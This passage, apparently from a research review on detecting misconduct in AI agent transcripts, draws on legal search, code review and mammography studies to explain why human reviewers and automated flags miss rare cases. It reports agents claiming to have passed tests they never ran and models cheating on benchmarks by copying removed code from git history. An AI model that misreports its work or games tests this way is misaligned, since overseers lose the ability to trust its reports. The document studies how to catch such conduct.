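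In response to a second prompt, the model checked whether the quotations supported each episode and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes (53.9%). Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 kept episodes to be genuine. This is high precision for such a large automatic count, and it suits a study of what kinds of misalignment developers complain about.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the wording of the second prompt mattered. The full version described eight reasons for rejecting an episode, and with it the model kept 56% of the episodes in a sample. With only the basic criterion, the model kept 74%, a rate that would have raised the study's count to roughly 22,000 episodes. The stricter wording seems to have been right, because human readers judged 27 of 30 newly accepted episodes to be false positives. None of the published checks reran the first prompt with a preference for recall, so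 its effect on the count is unknown.

One of the eight reasons matters especially for false reports. Under the prompt, the model had to reject a claim that an agent had failed to do something if the quotations showed only the agent's words, since the action might have happened outside the recorded chat. This reason accounted for 36% of rejections, or about 4,900 episodes. The rule is sensible for chat exports that leave out tool calls. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used many of the same *SWE-chat* sessions, treated a missing action as grounds for calling an agent's claim unsupported. The session in which the agent reported passing tests without running any would count as a problem in their study, but in the study by Tang and colleagues it would count only if the developer had objected.

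The same definition affects the estimate of recall. Two annotators read 30 sessions and gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the valid episodes. An unnoticed false claim did not count as a valid episode, so missing one did not lower the score. If the billing developer never complained, an empty list would earn full marks. A review tool would mislead an evaluator if it displayed this empty list as "no misalignment found" instead of "no developer complaint found", which would be accurate.

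### Summaries by a separate model

The 9.4% figure does not apply to summaries that another model writes for the evaluator, because that model can read the whole log and the evaluator can tell it what to include. No published study seems to have counted what such summaries omit from long agent transcripts, but some studies have tested related tasks.

The closest measurement comes from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 100 *SWE-chat* sessions where a developer later objected to something the agent had decided. The models read each session up to the objection, and had to identify the decision that the developer should check and cite the evidence for it. Working from the original record, they cited at least one of the key passages in 34–55% of sessions, depending on the model. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in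 the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

A summary that cited none of the key passages would not point its reader directly to the problem. Some summaries might still describe the decision correctly while citing other passages, and a long summary can cover more than the most important decisions. But a developer had noticed these decisions, and models might do worse on those that nobody noticed.

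How the record is arranged makes some difference. Sun and colleagues used fixed rules to group each request with the actions and responses that followed. With this arrangement, the models cited a key passage in 37–61% of sessions. The grouping achieved this gain without extra model calls and kept the links to the original record intact.

Another way to shorten a transcript is to have a model pick out the suspicious excerpts. Quan and colleagues tried this on 800 examples, with Qwen 3.5 Flash as the judge. Its AUROC was 0.977 with the full text and 0.958 when it picked the excerpts itself. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked them, the AUROC fell to 0.879. The same judge read the excerpts in both cases, so the loss came from what the weaker model had left out. This is a reason for caution about analyses like the Docent example, in which a larger model worked only from a small model's summaries.

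Shortening transcripts sometimes does little harm. METR had a model rewrite agents' reasoning to at most half its length, and judges detected misconduct about as well as before. But the prompt asked the model to keep all the key information, and the agents' commands and outputs stayed in the transcripts. Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent messages before extracting episodes. When they repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without cuts, 82% of the episodes found in either version appeared in both. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between model calls.

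Leaving out detail can help people find misconduct. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises each action by its general purpose and groups similar actions from different runs. The summaries deliberately omit names and project-specific details so that the groups don't reflect which software the agent was working on. The summaries made discovery more efficient, and users could still open the original information behind each point. The benefit depends on the misconduct having an unusual purpose. If message 141 of the billing run were summarised as "run the tests", it would be hard to notice in a large group of ordinary test runs.

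## Experiments on search, order and comparison views

Like reviewers of agent transcripts, lawyers have had to find the important documents in files too large to read in full. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well keyword search helped them do this. The lawyers knew the case well but still badly overestimated how much they had found.

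### Lawyers searching by keyword

The file held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Blair later identified the case, in *STAIRS Redux* (1996), as a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system. The defence used STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for combinations of words.

Two defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyers rated the documents that came back and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, which meant they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

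Blair and Maron then estimated recall for 40 of the requests. Relevant documents usually made up less than 2% of the file, so a random sample of the whole file would have contained too few. They instead sampled documents that a query had narrowly missed. For a query that required the terms A, B, C and D, they might look at documents containing A, B and C but not D. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such sets, each leaving out at least one of the four terms but not all. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that their own searches had missed them.

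Recall averaged 20%, ranging from 3% to 79%. The 20% average is a maximum, because any relevant documents outside the sampled sets would lower it. Precision averaged 79%.

The high precision helps explain the lawyers' confidence. They saw only the documents that matched a query, and about four in five of those were useful. A searcher can judge precision by reading the results, but the results don't show how many relevant documents use other words. Blair calls this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from Don Swanson, an earlier researcher.

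Many of the missed documents described the relevant events in unexpected terms. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who may have been to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another search, for a device known as "trap correction", the researchers found four more names for the same device and stopped after 40 hours only because they had run out of time.

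The lawyers were much better at recognising relevant documents than at predicting their wording. When they unknowingly rated the same documents twice, their ratings were almost perfectly consistent. Evaluators who search transcripts by keyword also have trouble predicting wording, as Dubois and colleagues found when their search terms missed clear refusals. A language model that searches by meaning should do better, since it can connect an "unfortunate situation" with an accident. But the evaluator still has to describe the conduct in advance, and finding thirty real cases of one kind of cheating is no evidence that other kinds are absent. Evaluators may also be less consistent than the lawyers, because a document about an accident is easier to recognise than a false claim when the evidence against it is seventy messages away.

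Narrowing a search makes matters worse. Blair and Maron point out that a two-word query finds a document only if the searcher thinks of both words and the document contains both. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

For a five-word query with every probability at 0.7, the product is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This assumes that the words occur independently, which exaggerates the loss, because words about the same subject tend to appear together. Filters in a transcript tool can also compound losses. If an evaluator keeps only failed runs, then only long ones, then only those with a confident flag, each step shortens the list and probably makes it more precise, but it can also remove real cases.

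In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) replied that such low recall is normal for narrow searches and that broader queries would have found more. He cited an evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents. Narrow Medlars searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, while broad ones had 89% recall and 20% precision but required looking through 500 to 600 documents each. He also objected that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it.

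Both objections are fair, but neither explains the gap between 75% and 20%. The lawyers could have asked for broader queries at any time, but they didn't because they thought they already had what they needed.

### Technology-assisted legal review

Later legal tools depend less on the searcher's vocabulary. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a method that starts from a short query, a topic description or a single relevant document. The program selects documents, the reviewer marks each as relevant or not, and the program uses those judgements to select more, until the reviewer has seen nearly all the relevant documents. Once a reviewer marks a memo about an "unfortunate situation" as relevant, the program can look for similar memos that never mention an accident.

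Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed a 2009 exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Two teams that combined software with human judgement completed five requests for documents between them. They averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, although people read only 0.5% to 4.1% of the collection for each request. One request was for anything about altering, keeping or destroying evidence, and the team found 76% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack concluded that the exercise's human assessors could not have matched these results by reading everything.

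The answer key may have favoured the teams somewhat. It started from the assessors' judgements, and a senior lawyer reconsidered only those that a team had appealed. Any mistake that the assessors and the teams shared stayed in the key. Cormack had also worked on one of the two teams. The 77% isn't directly comparable with the 20% from 1985, because the documents, requests and ways of estimating recall all differed.

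Human help with a search doesn't always improve it. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a 2016 exercise in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two efforts that combined software with human assistance scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the share of relevant documents among the first R that a method selects, where R is the number of relevant documents in the collection. Grossman and colleagues set out to investigate whether factors other than human involvement explain part of the difference, as they may. A simulated reviewer judged the selected documents, so the exercise did not test whether a person would recognise a relevant one.

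The main difficulty with transcripts would be recognising a bad one. An evaluator who has found one agent claiming to have run tests it never ran could use active learning to find more. But if that evaluator mistakenly marks the billing run as harmless, the program will rank similar runs lower, and the evaluator will be less likely to see them. Active learning also needs examples of bad transcripts, which are scarce when only one in 500 is bad. A team would still have to sample the discarded transcripts to learn what it had missed.

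### Result order in web search

Most search tools rank their results, and people look mainly at the top ones. Those are usually also the most relevant, so this alone doesn't show that order affects what people choose. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, separated the effect of position from that of relevance by changing the order of Google's results without telling users.

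Researchers recorded the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. In the second phase, some students saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and others saw all the results in reverse order. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked from its title, snippet and address.

Students looked at the top two abstracts about equally often but clicked the first much more often. The table combines the normal and swapped conditions and counts the pages where students clicked only one of the top two.

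| Judges' rating of the two abstracts | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance clearly affected clicks, but the first result got most of them even when the second was better. The data come from a small group of students who each contributed several pages, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

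The standard way to describe such behaviour is the examination model:

P(click) = P(looking at that rank) × P(judging the result relevant)

In the model's simplest form, the first factor depends only on the rank and the second only on the result. Researchers can then estimate how much attention each rank gets by moving the same result between ranks. If people click a result 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 5, the second factor is the same in both cases, so under this model they look at rank 5 a third as often as rank 1.

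This simple form does not fit the eye-tracking data. Students looked at the top two abstracts about equally often, but when the two were equally relevant, clicks split 20 to 4 in favour of the first. The simple form predicts a roughly equal split. Joachims and colleagues attribute the difference to trust in the search engine. Rank therefore also affects the second factor, because people judge the same abstract more favourably when Google puts it first.

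In a transcript tool, a list headed "most suspicious first" could have both effects. Reviewers might never reach a bad run at rank 80, and if they did, its low position would be a reason to think it harmless. They would also first judge it by the information scent of its title or summary. A team could check its ranking by shuffling the list for some reviewers and comparing the results. Counting which runs reviewers opened or reported from the ranked list wouldn't work, because the ranking would have influenced those counts.

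A web searcher can stop at the first good answer, but an evaluator may have to open all of the top 50 runs. Rank would then have little effect on which of those 50 the evaluator looks at, though it could still affect how suspicious each one seems. The evaluator would not look at any run ranked below 50.

The reversed pages give some support to the foraging prediction that people stop sooner when a list is well ranked. Students looked at more abstracts when the order was reversed, and the average rank of the results they clicked rose from 2.66 to 4.03. This didn't fully compensate for the reversed order, as they clicked less often per query (0.64 times instead of 0.80) and chose less relevant results on average.

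### File order in code review

Code review is closer to transcript review than web search is, because the reviewer is looking for faults and may not know whether there are any. Common code review tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in the list affects a reviewer's chance of finding a bug in it.

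The 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files. They didn't know that two of the files each contained a bug. For 56 participants, the file with bug A came first and the file with bug B came last. For the other 50, the researchers renamed the files to swap these two.

Bug A was a condition that excluded customers at membership level 2 from a 10% discount. According to a comment above the code, the discount applies to levels 2 to 4. Bug B was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to UK orders.

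| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A: missing case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| B: missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of detecting bug A were 64% lower in last place (18/32) than in first place (34/22), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The odds for bug B were also lower in last place, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.346).

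The study is good evidence that position can affect detection, but it cannot show which kinds of fault are most vulnerable. The odds ratio was 2.75 for bug A, which a reader finds by comparing the code with its description. For bug B, a standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.1 for the odds ratio. Because that range includes 2.75, the data don't establish that position matters only for bugs like A, or that the billing run is especially vulnerable because it too requires a comparison.

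Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Roughly three quarters said a file's position had not influenced whether they found the bugs. Evaluation teams therefore shouldn't rely on reviewers to notice this effect in themselves.

In real projects the effect on bugs appears much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 code changes on GitHub. Among files that developers soon modified again, 56.7% of those in first position were part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation between position and later bug fixes was only 0.02. Even this small difference may not be due to position, because alphabetical order tends to put particular kinds of file in particular places, and only a large change has a thirtieth file.

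File order was more clearly associated with how much reviewers wrote. In a separate set of 219,476 changes, Fregnan and colleagues found fewer comments on later files, even after adjusting for lines added and deleted per file, whether the file was a test, and the number of commenters. But comments are a poor measure of whether a review worked. Rahman and colleagues found that files later involved in bug fixes had slightly higher odds of receiving a comment than other files, probably in part because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs. A transcript with many reviewer notes may likewise contain misconduct that nobody noticed.

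Evaluators can easily change the order of transcripts in a queue. If two people review the same batch, one could start from the top and the other from the bottom, so that no run comes late for both. Reordering messages within a transcript is riskier, because each message depends on what came before. The experiment's five files had only about 250 lines in total, so its results can't be used to predict how much attention a reader would have left at message 141 of the billing run. A second reader could start with the closing claims and work back to the commands that should support them.

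### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A comparison view shows two runs, or two groups of runs, side by side and directs the reader to the differences. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a case where this worked well. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% and the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%. In Transluce's reruns, the newer model was 11.4 percentage points behind.

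Docent compared GPT-5 Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex by pairing each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task. A judge model read more than 100 of these pairs and wrote a short explanation of each failure. The explanations suggested that GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of time during slow jobs, such as installing large packages or training a model. A count across the runs supported this, with GPT-5.1 Codex timing out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. The analysis took less than an hour.

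The count is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge model's comparisons. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence because excluding tasks with timeouts changes the mix of tasks, and GPT-5.1 Codex might have failed many of the excluded ones even with more time. Transluce concludes only that timeouts are the probable cause.

Transluce wanted to explain a drop in scores. Pairing failures with successes suits that purpose, but it is a poor way to look for dishonest reporting. The billing run passed its test, so it could appear only as the successful half of a pair, as the example of how to do the task properly. Tasks that both models always passed would produce no pairs.

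Showing the billing run beside another successful attempt at the same task might expose the false claim if the other agent ran all 61 tests, because a reader would see 61 beside 48 and wonder about the missing 13. But a payment server that times out for one agent will probably time out for the rest, and they may all skip the refund tests. Every attempt would then show 48, and a reader comparing them would see no discrepancy.

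Any view that shows only differences hides conduct that is equally common on both sides. For example, if 30% of each model's runs contain a false claim, the view shows no difference between the models. To find conduct that both sides share, a reader needs a standard from outside the runs, such as the task's instructions or the number of tests in the project.

### Comparing groups of runs without a query

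The comparison in Docent began with a question about failures. *Hodoscope* describes a way to compare groups of runs before anyone knows what to ask. The tool places similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map. For a group g and a point x on the map, it then calculates

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (average of f(x) over the other groups)

where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. Regions where Δ is positive appear in red, so a reviewer can see where to look first.

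The tool's developers used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that its designers removed from a software project. The project's git history, a record of past changes, still contained the original code. On the map, a cluster of actions that searched this history stood out for the model MiniMax-M2.5. After the test's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

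Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so each model probably lost two tasks, and chance could explain some of the drop. If those models were copying too, the behaviour was fairly common and showed up on the map only because MiniMax-M2.5 did it so much more.

The developers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the tool's suggested order, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They averaged the counts over ten trials on three sets of runs with known problems.

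| Set of runs | Full method | Without the comparison between groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The full method reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But comparing groups made a large difference on only one of the three sets. On the other two, starting with whatever the group did most often worked almost as well.

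Fixed rules decided which actions counted as misbehaviour, so the ranks measure how soon a bad action reaches the reader, not whether the reader would recognise it. The ranks also stop at the first case of misbehaviour, so they don't measure recall. In the case studies, the reviewers were the tool's own developers. Misbehaviour can be hard to recognise even when it is on screen. When the developers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the git history for a known fix, the model described the action as routine until it also received the report of the problem.

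*Hodoscope* acknowledges that the signal weakens when all groups behave alike, and that misconduct in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Comparing runs under different conditions can reveal behaviour that all models share, if that behaviour depends on the condition that changes. For ImpossibleBench, the developers compared GPT-5's runs on ordinary coding tasks with its runs on versions that an agent can pass only by cheating. For the billing task, an evaluator could compare runs in which the payment server works with runs in which it times out.

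Once a comparison has revealed a kind of misconduct, evaluators can describe it to a judge model and search for more cases. The developers tested this by adding six examples of cheating to a judge's instructions. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating that the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because it focused on the patterns in the examples. A team that adds examples to a judge's instructions should therefore retest the judge on kinds of misconduct that the examples don't cover.

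## Experiments on automatic flags and rare targets

An automatic aid can mislead a reviewer in two ways. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reviewer passes over message 141 of the billing run because no scanner marked it. A commission error is following a wrong flag or recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer reports an honest agent because of a false flag. Most measurements of these errors come from simulated flying and breast cancer screening.

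### Missed events in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automatic monitor with people who watched the instruments unaided. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and respond to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges.

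For half of the students, the monitor announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the monitor did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
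| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The monitor improved the overall score but also caused both kinds of error. If every event matters equally, the students were better off with it. An evaluator may not be better off with a scanner, because the cases it misses are likely to include the subtle ones.

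The students underestimated the monitor, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling reviewers how much a scanner misses is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent omission errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on such errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did here. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

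Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two-person crews and found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong automated instruction) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, while a missing alert doesn't. The crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second reviewer who sees the same flags may add little protection.

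### Cancers that the aid did not mark

Radiologists screening for breast cancer look through many normal X-rays for a few abnormal ones, often with software that marks suspicious areas. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when the software misses a cancer. They chose 60 cases, half with cancer. The software had left nine of the cancers unmarked and marked 11 others only in the wrong place.

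Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without. The table shows how often they correctly decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

| Type of case | With the marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with a mark | 92% | 87% |
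| Normal, no mark | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. With those six excluded, readers still caught fewer of the unmarked cancers when they had the software (33%) than when they didn't (54%).

The researchers added the unaided group afterwards, to explain the aided group's poor results, and could not assign readers at random. The aided group also did 9 percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant. If those 9 points reflect a general difference between the groups, the missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers. But the aided group had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), which should have helped it.

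The software usually placed about two marks per case, most of them false alarms, so an X-ray with no marks looked reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon, while others noticed something odd but took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. A transcript reviewer could likewise skip message 141, or read it and assume a scanner would have flagged anything serious.

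Readers may not notice when an aid gets worse. All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, but it missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four said it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. A transcript scanner could also start missing more when a new AI model misbehaves in unfamiliar ways.

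### Ability and caution

Readers can miss more bad cases because they have become worse at telling them from good ones, or because they have become more reluctant to report. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each case looks suspicious to some degree, that bad cases look more suspicious on average, and that the degree of suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups. It also assumes that the reader reports every case above some cut-off.

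Let H be the hit rate, the share of bad cases that the reader reports, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of good cases that the reader reports. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures the reader's ability. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reader with a higher c is more cautious and reports fewer cases.

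Suppose a reviewer has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is 0.22. Among 10,000 transcripts with a prevalence of 1%, the reviewer reports 80 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 7.5% of the reports are correct. If c rises to 1 while d′ stays the same, H falls to 0.52 and F to about 0.02, and the reviewer reports 52 bad transcripts and about 194 good ones. Precision rises from 7.5% to 21%, so a team that judged reviewers by precision would see an improvement, even though the reviewer misses 28 more bad transcripts.

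For the unmarked cases in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, these formulas give a d′ of 1.07 without the software and 0.75 with it, while c rises from 0.64 to 1.18. The increase in caution alone would have lowered the share of cancers caught from 46% to about 26%. These figures are rough because they pool different readers and cases, but they suggest that greater caution accounts for most of the drop.

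Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those cases (0.44 instead of 0.47), which is consistent with less careful looking.

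But the readers also correctly dismissed more of the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked (39% with AI, 21% without). Commission errors would have lowered that percentage. Readers may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain both changes. Every reader worked without AI first, so practice or memory of the cases could have contributed.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

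Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists resist wrong suggestions. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, while seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave participants reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

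| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares results on different mammograms, so harder cases could explain part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were simulated and that the figures don't transfer directly to practice. A real system that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

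Other studies found less deference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans that the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI's flag but only 23% when they saw it, while the most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

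Readers may also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI wrongly flagged more normal cases at the chosen threshold.

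In transcript review, the experience that matters is probably experience with the kind of work being judged. An evaluator who has run many test suites can use that knowledge to reject a false flag about one, while someone new to software engineering may have to accept the scanner's explanation.

### Trials in which AI improved detection

In real screening programmes, AI support has increased the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

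The AI marked suspicious areas and also determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The trial therefore supports the whole procedure but cannot show how much the marks contributed. A smaller experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, compared radiologists' readings of 150 examinations with and without AI support and found that average accuracy was higher with it.

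*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI viewer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it. They did not call women back more often when they used the viewer.

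The German viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" before a radiologist read them, which could encourage omission errors. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one radiologist used the viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. At the unaided rate, they would have found about 36 in the viewer group. Radiologists using the viewer may therefore have missed about 16 cancers, but the counts are small and radiologists may have chosen the viewer for examinations that already looked easy.

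The viewer also warned radiologists when they dismissed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed warnings that the radiologists accepted. If most of those cancers would otherwise have been missed, the viewer had a large net benefit even if the tag caused 16 misses.

Differences in how often the aid fails probably explain much of the contrast between these programmes and the laboratory studies. Let q be the share of bad cases that the aid flags, a the improvement in detection for flagged cases, and b the loss for unflagged ones. The aid raises total detection when

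q × a > (1 − q) × b

If the aid lowers detection of the bad cases it doesn't flag by 25 percentage points, as for the unmarked cancers in 2004, and raises detection of those it flags by 10 points, it has to flag more than 71% of bad cases to help. If it raises detection of flagged cases by 60 points, it has to flag more than 29%.

The value of a may be large for transcript scanners, because nobody opens most transcripts, whereas radiologists look at every X-ray. The chance of catching a particular bad run without a flag is often close to zero, so using a scanner can't lower it much. The drop could be serious for transcripts that people would have read anyway, such as a sample reserved for careful reading. Hiding the flags on that sample would avoid the problem with almost no downside.

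### Rare targets

The laboratory studies contain a far higher share of bad cases than evaluators usually see. This matters because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

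Filtering out unpromising cases only partly solves the problem. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade magazine, Wolfe notes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. If AI removed half of the examinations without losing any cancers, the rate among the rest would still be only 0.8%. The scanner in the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts does better, since 12 of the 300 transcripts it flags are bad, but a reviewer would still open an average of 24 harmless transcripts for each bad one.

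Some of this extra caution is reasonable for a person who wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the prevalence and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, signal detection theory puts the best criterion at

c = ln((1 − p) / (p × k)) / d′

With a prevalence of 1%, a d′ of 2.12 and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad (k = 1), the best c is 2.16. A reviewer who used it on 10,000 transcripts would report about 14 of the 100 bad ones and raise 6 false alarms. The reviewer would maximise the number of correct verdicts but miss 86% of the bad transcripts. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is zero. The reviewer would then report about 86 bad transcripts and about 1,430 good ones, which somebody would have to check. If a team asks reviewers to be "accurate" without saying how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, each reviewer has to choose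 a value for k.

The 30% figure from the image searches doesn't carry over to transcript review, which involves reading and comparison rather than spotting an object, but the incentive to become more cautious still applies. Planted test cases, which airport screeners also see, are one way to make targets less rare.

People can also miss a target because they have just found another one. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. When Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays in a 1990 experiment, readers missed more of the abnormalities that were already there. A transcript reviewer who confirms that an agent looked up an answer online might similarly close the transcript before reaching a false claim in the agent's closing report. Review software could keep the transcript open until the reviewer has checked that report.

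### Reviews and critiques written by models

A flag points to a passage, while a model-written critique also explains what is supposedly wrong with it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people at finding errors in code. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

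Later studies examined what people stop noticing when they have such help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues gave 29 professional developers code to review. Some worked without help. Others started from a finished review, written by ChatGPT in one condition, and could delete or rewrite its comments and add their own.

The developers accepted most of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the places it pointed to. Those who started from its review reported more low-severity issues, but the number of higher-severity issues did not differ significantly. Starting from a finished review saved no time and did not affect the developers' confidence.

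*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls such reviews counterproductive as a starting point, because developers overlook problems elsewhere in the code. The counts don't support a conclusion that strong. Developers' attention narrowed, but the experiment did not show that they found fewer serious issues, although with 29 developers it could easily have missed a drop. A judge model's list of suspicious messages would probably narrow a transcript reader's attention in the same way. For example, if the list contained only a failed login at message 60 of the billing run, the reader would have less reason to look at message 141.

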